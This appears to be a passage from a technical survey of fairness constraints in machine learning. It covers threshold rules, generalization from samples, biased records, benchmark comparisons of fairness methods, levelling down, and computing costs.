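*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found the same threshold structure for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. It assumes that detaining a defendant is worthwhile if their risk of violent crime exceeds some level c. Without a constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone above c. Under demographic parity, the best rule is to detain the riskiest people in each group until all groups have the same detention rate, which generally requires a different threshold for each group.

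For equal false positive rates, the proof swaps people within a group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20% risk of offending and releases others from the same group with a 50% risk. Eight of the ten would not have offended. If the court releases the ten, it can detain 16 of the riskier people without detaining more innocent people, and it stops eight offenders instead of two. A swap like this improves any rule that doesn't use a threshold within each group.

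The conflict remains even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while half of the other group has a 10% risk and half has 30%. Both groups average 20%, but if courts detain everyone above 25%, they detain nobody in the first group and half of the second. Using records from Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that demographic parity would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9% if the number of detainees stayed the same.

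The proof assumes that the court knows the true risks, that these risks vary continuously, and that only immediate costs and benefits matter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a single threshold as one form of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard. It does so only if the risk estimates measure conduct. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a single threshold on predicted arrests holds that group to a stricter standard.

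### Models that may not use the attribute

Group-specific thresholds require knowing each applicant's group, but a model trained with Zafar and colleagues' constraint makes decisions without it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley proved in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that such a blind model is never more accurate than group thresholds with the same acceptance rates. If the blind model accepts 50 people from each group, thresholds can be set to accept the 50 in each group with the highest chance of success. The blind model is equally accurate only if it picks the same people.

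A model that doesn't see group membership usually can't bring acceptance rates closer without reordering people within a group, because it has to change the rates through features that only partly predict membership. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, men have the higher acceptance rate, and the model follows Menon and Williamson's rule with c = 50% and λ = 0.4. A woman whose features suggest an 80% chance of being a man needs a 62% chance of success to be accepted, while a woman whose features suggest a 20% chance of being a man needs only 38%. If the first woman had a 60% chance of success and the second had a 40% chance, the model would reject the first and accept the second, because the first woman's features are more typical of men. This is the most accurate blind rule, so better training would not remove the reordering.

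Lipton and colleagues produced the effect with Zafar's own code. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring depended only on work experience. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. The constrained model raised the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's by giving weight to hair length. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost their offers, and several long-haired men gained offers.

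Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the hair-length problem using about 9,000 real applications to a US master's programme in computer science. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Features such as country and interests gave only weak information about gender. On test data, the constraint changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women, and could not raise the ratio between women's and men's admission rates above 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to almost 100% with less than a 1% drop in accuracy.

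A blind constraint also gives developers an incentive to add features that predict gender and have nothing to do with the job, because doing so can improve the trade-off between accuracy and parity. If the features reveal gender completely, a sufficiently flexible blind model can reproduce the group thresholds exactly. Lipton and colleagues think the law should treat such a model with the same suspicion as one that uses gender openly.

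The theorem is of little use to a lender who is not allowed to apply group thresholds. That lender has to choose between a blind model with a constraint and one without, and may reasonably accept some reordering to reduce the overall gap.

Thresholds also work well only when the underlying probabilities are good. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) describe a case in which correcting a finished model fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a test result matches it 90% of the time, with the two independent given the outcome. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier returns group membership. Post-processing has only that output and group membership to use, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which is wrong 50% of the time.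 A model trained under the constraint would use the test result and be wrong 10% of the time.

### From a sample to the population

These results assume the developer knows the true probabilities, but in practice the developer estimates both the model and its disparity from a sample. If the sample contains 500 people from a group and the model approves 30% of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. For the difference between two such groups, it is about 3 points. A measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a true gap of 5 points, even if the developer chose the model before seeing the data.

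Training makes this worse because it selects a model that meets the constraint on one particular sample. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, and in the population each approves 35% of one group and 25% of the other. In a sample with 500 people from each group, about 40 of the models will show a gap below 5 points by chance. Training with a 5-point cap picks one of those 40, even though its gap in the population is 10 points.

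Woodworth and colleagues proved that this problem is real and not just a weakness of the available bounds. They constructed a case in which a model satisfies the constraint in training, but its disparity in the population grows with the number of models the developer could have chosen. Their remedy is to train a model under the constraint on half the data, then use the other half to fit Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. This correction has only four parameters, so it has little room to fit chance patterns, and the bound on the remaining disparity no longer depends on the model's complexity. Removing a true gap of 3 points this way adds at most 3 points of error. However, the correction uses group membership at decision time.

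The number of records required for this grows in proportion to 1/(α²P), where α is the largest acceptable gap in error rates and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. Halving α quadruples the number. If group B's defaulters make up 1% of the population, the developer needs ten times as many records as if they made up 10%. No algorithm can avoid this, because even detecting a gap of that size takes a similar number of records.

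Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* that a model that meets the 80% rule in training does not quite meet it on new data. They also split the data, but within the Lagrangian approach, using one half to train the model's weights and the other to adjust the multipliers in response to constraint violations. For versions of the algorithm with extra assumptions, they proved that the difference between violations on the second half and in the population depends on the number of constraints and the size of that half, but not on the model's complexity.

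Their experiments used simplified algorithms without that guarantee. The table gives averages over 100 runs with neural networks, which they made larger than necessary so that overfitting would be visible. The violation is how far, in percentage points, the most violated constraint missed its limit. The limits were a version of the 80% rule on Adult and near-equal true positive rates on COMPAS.

| Data and method | Violation in training | Violation on test data | Test error |
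|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no constraint | 7.7 | 7.5 | 15.6% |
| Adult, all data for both | 0 | 1.1 | 15.6% |
| Adult, split data | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.4 | 4.6 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS, all data for both | none | 3.8 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS, split data | none | 0.4 | 37.8% |

On Adult, the ordinary constraint already removed most of the violation. On COMPAS, the unconstrained network had almost no violation on its training data, so the constraint had very little to correct, and most of the violation on test data remained. Splitting the data fixed this but left fewer examples for learning the weights, which probably explains the higher error. On a fourth dataset, in which Google matches business listings, splitting did not change the violations.

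Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, offer a more optimistic theorem. Suppose a developer wants a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible and whose constraints hold to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. For a family of models with complexity d, it suffices to have on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

records. Ordinary training without constraints needs the same order of records, so in this sense constraints don't make learning harder. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still uses this definition of successful constrained learning.

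The formula applies separately to every distribution that appears in a constraint, so a limit on the false positive rate in group B needs as many defaulters from group B as the formula requires. The result also agrees with Woodworth and colleagues, since d appears in the formula, so a complex model needs more data to keep its constraints.

Chamon and Ribeiro argue that training with a fairness penalty does not guarantee that the model will keep the disparity within a particular limit. Standard theory shows only that the sum of loss and penalty will be about the same on new data as on the training data.

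Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem assumes that someone can solve the constrained problem. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for linear models and approximate equalized odds, finding even a near-optimal solution takes exponential time in the worst case, provided that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a practical Lagrangian method, but their proof for it requires convex losses, so it covers only stand-ins for approval and error rates. All these sampling results also require new cases to come from the same population as the records.

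### When a constraint corrects biased records

In the results so far, the records were correct, so a constraint could only reduce accuracy. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that when records misrepresent one group, a constraint can make the model predict the true outcomes more accurately.

Here is an example that fits their assumptions. Groups A and B each have 90 applicants with strong applications and 90 with weak ones. In each group, 60 of the strong applicants and 30 of the weak ones would repay. The most accurate policy is to approve only the strong applicants in both groups. But the records are missing two thirds of group B's repayers, chosen at random. This leaves 20 who repaid and 30 who defaulted among B's strong applicants, so ordinary training produces a model that refuses all of group B.

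| Policy | Errors in the records | True errors | True positive rates in the records (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in A only | 90 | 150 | 67%, 0% |
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 100 | 120 | 67%, 67% |
| Approve nobody | 120 | 180 | 0%, 0% |

Equal opportunity rules out the policy in the first row. Among the policies that satisfy it, approving the strong applicants in both groups has the fewest errors in the records and is also the best policy in reality. This works because losing repayers from the records at random doesn't change the share with strong applications (20 of 30 in the records, 60 of 90 in reality). Group A also has to be large enough, because if B made up more than three quarters of the population, approving nobody would produce fewer errors in the records.

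The right constraint depends on the kind of bias. In this example, demographic parity would rule out the best policy, because strong applicants make up 50% of A's records and 42% of B's. Equalized odds would work, but it would fail if the records listed the missing repayers as defaulters, because the best policy would then appear to have a false positive rate of 33% in group A and 47% in group B. Equal opportunity can handle such false labels, but with these numbers only if B makes up less than three eighths of the population.

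Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, equally noisy outcomes in both groups, and equal true base rates. The last assumption matters most. If only a quarter of group B had strong applications, the best policy would have a true positive rate of 40% in B, and equal opportunity would rule out that policy even with perfect records. Blum and Stangl cite offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption is plausible there, but a developer has to justify it with outside evidence, because biased records can't confirm it. With that evidence, counting each recorded repayer in group B three times would also recover the best policy in the example.

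Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to arbitrary populations and families of models, as long as the bias isn't too severe. The most accurate model must still already be fair and robust. The extension therefore doesn't help in this section's opening example under demographic parity, because the perfect predictor there violates the constraint.

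### When the records omit people

In Blum and Stangl's model, people go missing from the records at random. Lenders and police officers don't choose people at random, and this can reverse their conclusion. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that a model adjusted for fairness on records from a prejudiced earlier policy will reflect the same prejudice.

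Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay. A loan officer approved all 100 in group A but held group B to a higher standard and approved only the 60 with the highest scores. The bank has repayment records only for people who received loans. It trains a new model that approves 80 of A's 100 recorded repayers and the top 48 of B's 60. In those records, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, so equal opportunity holds exactly. But the 40 repayers whom the officer refused have lower scores than everyone in B's records, so the new model refuses them too. Among all 100 of B's repayers, the true positive rate is 48%, which is 32 points below A's.

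Held-out data would not reveal the gap, because they omit the same 40 people. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. The bank would have to learn about the people it refuses, for instance by lending to a random sample of them. That is costly, and in some fields, such as bail, a similar experiment would be hard to justify.

### Effects on the people who receive a favourable decision

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off, but all the criteria so far treat an approval as a benefit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves, in a model of a single round of lending, that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each harm the group they are supposed to help, even where an unconstrained lender would do no harm.

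Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Of the 100 applicants in Group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

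| Approved in group B | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7 |
| 40 | +9.5 |
| 80 | −0.5 |

Without a constraint, the bank approves 20 people in group B. A constraint that raises this to 40 reduces the bank's profit and helps the group. But if group A is much larger and the bank wants to approve 80% of it, demographic parity leads the bank to approve 80 people in group B, and group B's average score falls. Equal opportunity can lower that average further. If the bank approves 95% of group A's repayers, it has to approve about 94 people in group B to match that rate, and group B's average score falls by 4 points.

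A constraint does this kind of harm only if it pushes lending well past the point at which a loan benefits the borrower. This is most likely when the bank can't tell who in group B will repay, as with the 60 people at 50%. The unconstrained bank does no harm in this example because its break-even point, 80%, is higher than the borrowers'. A lender who profits from loans that usually end badly for the borrower could do harm without any constraint.

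*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes to constrain the later effect of a model's decisions directly. The developer measures how an earlier model's decisions affected each person, for example by the change in their credit score, and trains a new model subject to limits on that measure. This requires follow-up data, which many standard datasets lack, including Adult, which contains no decisions to follow up.

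## Benchmark comparisons of disparity and accuracy

Benchmark comparisons measure how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy on real records, which the proofs don't establish. They run many methods on the same records, with the same preparation and the same training and test splits. Papers that introduce new methods don't settle which method loses the least accuracy, because each research group prepares the data in its own way. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracies different papers report for Adult vary by as much as 17 percentage points.

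### Variation between random splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested four methods on five datasets. The methods were Zafar's covariance constraint, Kamishima's penalty, a technique that edits each feature until its distribution matches across groups, and one that trains a separate model for each group. The datasets were Adult, two versions of the COMPAS records, German Credit (1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings) and Ricci (118 firefighters who took a promotion exam). They ran each method on ten random splits, training on two thirds of the records each time.

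No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the same method could give very different results on different splits of the data. For men and women in the Adult dataset, Zafar's constraint may have been the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on average, but the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions had a large standard deviation. A good result on a single split may therefore be largely due to chance.

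Small test sets make some of this variation unavoidable. A test set made from a third of German Credit contains about 230 people of one sex and 100 of the other. If a model approves three quarters of each group, the difference between the two approval rates has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as many of the gaps researchers want to remove.

The problem is worse for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeated an audit of COMPAS on 20 random splits. For one small subgroup, the gap in favourable decisions exceeded a fixed limit in roughly half the splits, while a test that allowed for the group's size gave the same result in all of them.

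When a benchmark reports the largest gap between any two groups, the result can also depend on just a few people in the test set. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, measured an equalized odds gap of 100 points for one COMPAS model, but the test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap was 30 points. Narla's models were untuned, so they don't show what a careful developer could achieve, but a rate based on one person wouldn't be meaningful even for a tuned model.

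### Rankings of methods

Han and colleagues compared only methods that act during training and don't need a person's group at decision time. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of tables and images, plus some on text. The best overall trade-off came from a penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between predictions and group membership. Unlike covariance, HSIC can detect nonlinear dependence. The penalty did less well on images than on tables.

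For most of the methods, a larger penalty weight gave a smaller disparity, so a developer could control the trade-off. The exception was adversarial training, whose results followed no consistent pattern. On tabular and image data, disparity fluctuated more than accuracy during training. Stopping training a little earlier or later may therefore produce a model with similar accuracy but a noticeably different disparity.

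Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, covered far more datasets, assembling a corpus of 44 called FairGround. They formed 136 scenarios by pairing each dataset with different sensitive attributes. They then ran seven fairness methods and an unconstrained baseline on five splits of each scenario, producing 5,440 models. Three methods tended to rank well: adversarial training, the grid search by Agarwal and colleagues, and *learning fair representations*, which re-encodes the records to hide group membership. But their rankings varied considerably across scenarios, and none consistently beat the rest.

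Many methods changed accuracy or disparity by no more than one percentage point from the baseline. A small loss of accuracy means little if disparity hardly changed either. Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict how much each method would change the equalized odds gap. One characteristic that influenced these predictions was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute, which fits Menon and Williamson's result that the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on this kind of overlap.

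A ranking also depends on what the developer needs the model to produce. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested ten methods on six datasets, with five splits each. Instead of averaging over everything, they set limits on disparity and asked how well each method could perform within them. One task was to predict public health insurance coverage from US census survey data, where an unconstrained model was 78.8% accurate. A strict limit required that the rate of positive predictions for each sex, age group and racial group stay within 10% of the overall rate. Only two methods had a setting that met it:

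| Method | Accuracy within the 10% limit | Accuracy within a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| The game by Agarwal and colleagues | 49.6% | 72.3% |

The order reversed when Defrance and colleagues measured disparity in scores instead of decisions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A fairness penalty designed for scores matched the unconstrained model's AUROC of 81% under every limit, while the two methods in the table fell to about 71% or lower because they are designed to produce yes-or-no decisions. However, the penalty could not meet either limit on decisions in the table. A bank that automates its decisions and a hospital that shows doctors a risk score could therefore reasonably choose different methods. Learning fair representations met strict limits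 on scores for multiple groups, but its AUROC was only 63%, so ranking methods by disparity alone would overrate it.

Some organizations protect privacy by training on artificial records, which they generate with enough noise to hide any individual's data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that post-processing methods, such as separate thresholds, remained reliable on these records, while methods that change the data or the training were more fragile.

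### Unprocessing

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two common flaws in comparisons between constraints and post-processing. First, the methods start from different models, so a constraint may look better only because its underlying model was better. Second, constrained models usually leave some disparity, while researchers typically make post-processing remove all of it. A constrained model with a 5-point gap may then be more accurate just because it didn't have to close that gap.

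Cruz and Hardt remove both flaws with a step they call *unprocessing*:

1. Take the scores of a constrained model and give each group whatever threshold maximizes accuracy, ignoring fairness. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in those scores.
2. Do the same for every other model, and pick the most accurate one.
3. Set new group thresholds for that model, this time with a cap on the equalized odds gap, and compare the result with constrained models that have the same gap.

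Suppose ordinary training gives model A, with 83% accuracy and a 30-point gap, and constrained training gives model B, with 79% accuracy and a 5-point gap. Neither model is better on both measures. Unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 81%, still below A's 83%, so B's scores are less informative than A's. If adjusting A's thresholds to limit its gap to 5 points leaves it with 80% accuracy, then this adjustment gives higher accuracy than constrained training at the same gap.

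Cruz and Hardt ran their main experiments on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. The five tasks were to predict income, employment, health coverage, commuting time and whether someone had moved house, and each had 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The groups compared were the four largest racial categories. They combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods, making 20 combinations including the unconstrained versions. They trained each combination 50 times with random settings, for 1,000 models per task. They used 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing models and thresholds, and 20% for testing. They then repeated all five tasks with only white and Black people and ran the same experiment on a US medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models.

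In all 11 scenarios, the most accurate model, once group thresholds were applied, matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Constrained models varied widely in how closely they met equalized odds, whereas thresholds could be adjusted after training to reach a chosen level of disparity.

In the main experiments, ordinary training produced the most accurate unprocessed model on only two of the five tasks. On two others, the most accurate model came from a method that removes correlations between the features and race before training, and on the fifth it came from Agarwal's grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may gain accuracy from the extra computation they use. Their evidence favours using thresholds to set the final level of disparity, whatever method produced the scores.

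The result fits a proof by Hardt and colleagues that thresholds are close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Models built from many small decision trees probably produce such scores on large tables. Woodworth and colleagues gave an example in which post-processing fails badly, but Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their models.

### When group thresholds are not available

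The main limit on this conclusion is that group thresholds require the sensitive attribute for every decision. Defrance and colleagues note that collecting it is often infeasible and raises privacy concerns. Cruz and Hardt's comparison doesn't show which model is best for a lender who lacks the attribute or isn't allowed to use it. Han and colleagues' results are more relevant to such a lender, since all their methods can work without the attribute.

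The conclusion is also untested on images and text, where scores may be further from optimal. On the medical survey, with about 49,000 records, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate advantage for some other method. Exact equalized odds may also require randomizing decisions for every group but one. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a 5-point gap made randomization unnecessary. A developer who can tolerate a small gap should probably allow it.

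### Large losses in clinical models, negligible ones in public policy

Estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce model performance conflict more than the rankings do. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models to predict patients' outcomes from health records. They tested six forms of fairness penalty at various strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. Penalizing differences between the groups' distributions of predictions worsened several measures of performance within groups in nearly every case. The effects on other fairness measures, including whether a given risk score means the same thing in each group, varied from case to case.

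In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa and colleagues tested the assumed trade-off between fairness and accuracy in several public policy problems where an agency has to allocate limited resources. They found the trade-off negligible in practice.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two groups of researchers used their models for different tasks. A doctor may use the predicted risk itself, and a penalty can distort that number for everyone. Suppose 20% of one group of patients and 10% of another will return to hospital within a month. If the predicted risks must have the same distribution in both groups, they must also have the same average, for example 15%. The model then understates the first group's risk by 5 percentage points on average and overstates the second group's by the same amount,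 without improving predictions for either group.

An agency with a fixed number of places only needs to decide who gets one. Suppose it has 200 places and can equalize its coverage of two groups by replacing 10 people near the cutoff, who each have a 50% chance of needing help, with 10 people just below it, who each have a 48% chance. The expected number of places that go to people in need falls by 0.2, or 0.1% of the 200 places. Everyone's score and the order of people within each group stay the same.

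Making an allocation fairer can reduce accuracy more than this. If the agency had to replace 60 people who each had a 60% chance of needing help with 60 who had a 20% chance, it would lose 24 correct choices out of 200. So the public policy results support the view that fairness often takes away little accuracy when a decision rule has many close calls, but they don't refute the clinical results. A developer can estimate the loss in advance by checking how far down the list the agency would have to go to equalize coverage.

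The accuracy loss can also depend on which outcomes the researcher treats as true. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 students that records both their actual school results and other people's guesses about them. They trained models on the guesses, which they assumed to be more biased. As the disparity shrank, the models became less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results. Methods that had looked better on the usual trade-off between accuracy and disparity did worse on the actual results. These findings agree with Blum and Stangl's proof that a fairness constraint can correct for biased records. However, the dataset is small, and few others have both kinds of label.

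### Levelling down

A model can close a gap between groups by serving the disadvantaged group better or the other group worse. The second is called *levelling down*, and a disparity measure does not distinguish it from the first. Zafar and colleagues' constraint levelled down on the Bank dataset, where neither group gained favourable predictions. This may matter little if the prediction only leads to a sales call about a deposit account, but in lending it would mean refusing people loans for no one's benefit.

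Narla's tests on consumer loans included a more extreme case. The model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Group thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97. But the share of borrowers predicted to default, which the ratio does not show, rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. The fairness constraint may not account for the whole increase, because the thresholds were also set for a different accuracy target from the original model's.

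Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same problem in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods reduced disparities by making predictions worse for all groups, with the largest losses in the groups on which the models had performed best. Many of the methods harmed the most disadvantaged group. Zietlow and colleagues argue that techniques designed for simple models are unsuitable for large networks. Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, so a constraint has little to correct, as in Cotter and colleagues' COMPAS experiment. Zietlow and colleagues instead generated additional training examples adaptively, which was the only method they tested that improved performance for the disadvantaged groups.

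Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that researchers rarely measure or report enough to justify levelling down. They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor for every group instead of a cap on the difference between groups. For true positive rates, training then solves

minimize L(θ) subject to TPR(group) ≥ r for every group

where r is the lowest acceptable rate. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A constraint that requires equal rates permits a model that finds 70% in both, which misses more cancers in A and helps nobody in B. A floor of 80% rules out that model. It requires the developer to find more cancers in B and doesn't penalize good results in A.

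A model could meet a floor by flagging every patient, so the developer also has to limit false alarms. If the model's scores are less informative for group B, a lower threshold will find more of B's cancers but also send more healthy people in B for further tests. Better data or features could avoid that trade-off. A floor may also leave a 10-point gap in place, which is hard to accept where the law or a policy requires equal treatment. The case for a floor seems strong in medicine, because a missed diagnosis in one group doesn't help another. It is weaker for a fixed number of jobs or school places, because giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other. With any constraint, developers can easily publish each group's rates before and after applying it, which would immediately show any levelling down.

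### What the standard datasets can show

Most of these comparisons rely on a few public datasets, some of which contain little disparity to remove. Han and colleagues trained models without a fairness method ten times on each dataset, with different splits. The table gives the average gaps and their standard deviations, in percentage points, for some of the datasets.

| Dataset and groups | Records | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
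|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| German Credit, sex | 1,000 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
| Folktables income, sex | 195,665 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Folktables moving house, race | 80,329 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

On German Credit, the gaps vary so much that a method could appear to fix or cause a disparity by chance. Models that predict who moved house have almost no gap even without a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt similarly found that unconstrained models for moving house and employment had equalized odds gaps below 1 point when the only groups were white and Black people. The choice of groups also affects the gap. On the income task, the most accurate model's equalized odds gap was 38 points with four racial groups and 16 with two.

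German Credit is also old, with records from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Cruz and Hardt avoided the dataset partly for this reason. Both Friedler and colleagues and Han and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute here, so those results deserve little weight.

The COMPAS data are closer to a real decision because they describe actual defendants, but they record new arrests rather than new offences. Cruz and Hardt also excluded this dataset, citing measurement bias and label leakage, where the features contain information about the outcome that a court would not have had when it decided. A constrained model with equal error rates on these records may still have unequal error rates when measured against the offences people commit.

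Adult has enough records for fairly stable results, but its task is artificial, because no institution needs to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s. The size of the disparity depends on the task and the period. Without a fairness constraint, women receive favourable predictions at 33% of the rate for men on Adult, but at 79% on the Folktables income task, which almost meets the 80% rule. One likely reason is that about 25% of people in Adult exceed the income cutoff, compared with about 41% in the newer Folktables data.

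Folktables is the best of the four for comparing methods because its large samples make small differences measurable. But it too records survey answers, and no one gains or loses a loan because of a prediction. It also includes an outcome for everyone in the sample, so tests on it can't reveal the gaps that arise when a prejudiced earlier policy has kept people out of the records.

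## Measured computing cost

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to compare fairness methods on survey data. A developer who applies one method to one task needs far fewer, but usually still more than someone who ignores fairness. The extra computing comes from more work in each training step, repeated training, larger batches of records, and the search for a good cap or penalty weight. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that methods applied during training can require a lot of computing. Measured overheads range from a few percent to more than 20 times the ordinary training time.

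Searching for the right cap often adds more computing time than the slower training steps do. Suppose an ordinary training run takes an hour, and a developer tries four learning rates with three random starts each, for a total of 12 hours. If a fairness constraint makes each run 10% slower and the developer repeats all the runs for each of five caps, the total rises to 12 × 5 × 1.1 = 66 hours. Only 6 of the 54 added hours come from the slower steps.

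### What one finished model costs

For logistic regression with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, a standard convex solver needs roughly

I × (Nd² + d³) operations

for N records, d features and I iterations. The covariance equals θᵀa, where a = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ. The solver can compute a once, in about Nd operations. With 31,000 records and 50 features, that is 1.6 million operations, compared with 78 million for a single iteration. The constraint therefore adds very little to one solve, and the developer pays mainly by repeating the solve for several caps. The version for error rates costs more per cap, because its solver works through a series of convex problems.

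The reductions method by Agarwal and colleagues costs about

R × T

where T is the time for ordinary training and R is the number of rounds in the game. The real figure can be higher. To decide whether the game is over, the algorithm has to know how much the learner could still gain, and finding out means training another model. The grid search costs gᵠ × T, for g values of each multiplier and q dimensions. With ten values, that means 10 training runs for demographic parity between two groups and 1,000 for four groups. Equalized odds with four groups would take a million.

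In a neural network, a forward pass computes the prediction for a record, and a backward pass computes how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as long. If a forward pass costs F, then S steps with batches of B records cost 3FBS. Lagrangian training needs each group's approval or error rate, which it can calculate from predictions that the network has already made. It therefore costs about the same as ordinary training, unless the developer draws a second batch of B′ records for the constraint:

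3F × (B + B′) × S

A second batch as large as the first doubles the cost.

Adversarial training costs roughly

3 × (F + kA) × B × S

where A is the cost of a forward pass through the adversary and k is the number of times the adversary updates per step. If the adversary is 1% of the classifier's size and updates once per step, it adds 1%. Some versions compute two separate gradients for the classifier, one for accuracy and one for fooling the adversary. The second backward pass adds 2F per record, which raises the cost by two thirds.

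### Small groups and batch size

If a group makes up 1% of the data and the network trains on batches of 256 records, a batch contains 2.6 members of the group on average, and about 8% of batches contain none (0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.08). In a batch with three members, the group's approval rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, whatever the true rate is.

Estimating a 50% approval rate with a standard error of 5 points takes 0.25/0.05² = 100 members of the group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, that means about 10,000 records, or 39 ordinary batches of 256. Estimating a false positive rate takes more records because only members with a negative outcome count. If half of the group has a negative outcome, it takes 20,000. Using batches of 10,000 would require 39 times as much computation per step, although the network might then need fewer steps.

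Combining information from many small batches takes less computation. A Lagrangian multiplier does this automatically because it adds up the measured gaps over many steps, so the random errors partly cancel. They don't cancel this way under a penalty on the size of the gap. If both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, a batch of 256 will still show a gap of nearly 30 points on average, and the penalty will push the network to remove it.

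Another solution is to sample the small group more often. Kliachkin and colleagues draw the same number of records from every group when they estimate a constraint. With 128 members of the small group in each step, the standard error in the example falls to 4.4 points. But if the full dataset has 100,000 records, the group has only 1,000 members, and the network trains on each of them about 100 times for every pass through the rest of the data. The network can then more easily fit chance patterns in those 1,000 records, so the gap may close in training and reopen on new data.

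### Thirteen methods on one processor core

Islam and colleagues timed 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on a machine with 8 GB of memory, using one processor core. In one experiment they trained each variant on 100 to 31,000 records from the Adult dataset, and in a second they used 2 to 10 features. They subtracted the time for ordinary logistic regression, leaving only the time each method added.

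Post-processing was generally the fastest approach, and adding features did not slow it down. Resampling the records and editing each feature separately, two simple ways of repairing the data, were about as fast or faster. Most methods that act during training took longer, and their times grew more with the number of records than with the number of features. One of these methods was faster than post-processing. It trains a candidate model, tests it on reserved data, and returns no model if the candidate might break the fairness limit.

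The slowest data repair methods took orders of magnitude longer than the two simple ones. Some of the slow methods first identify the features through which group membership influences the outcome, and others solve a large optimization problem to change the records as little as possible. For several, running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of features.

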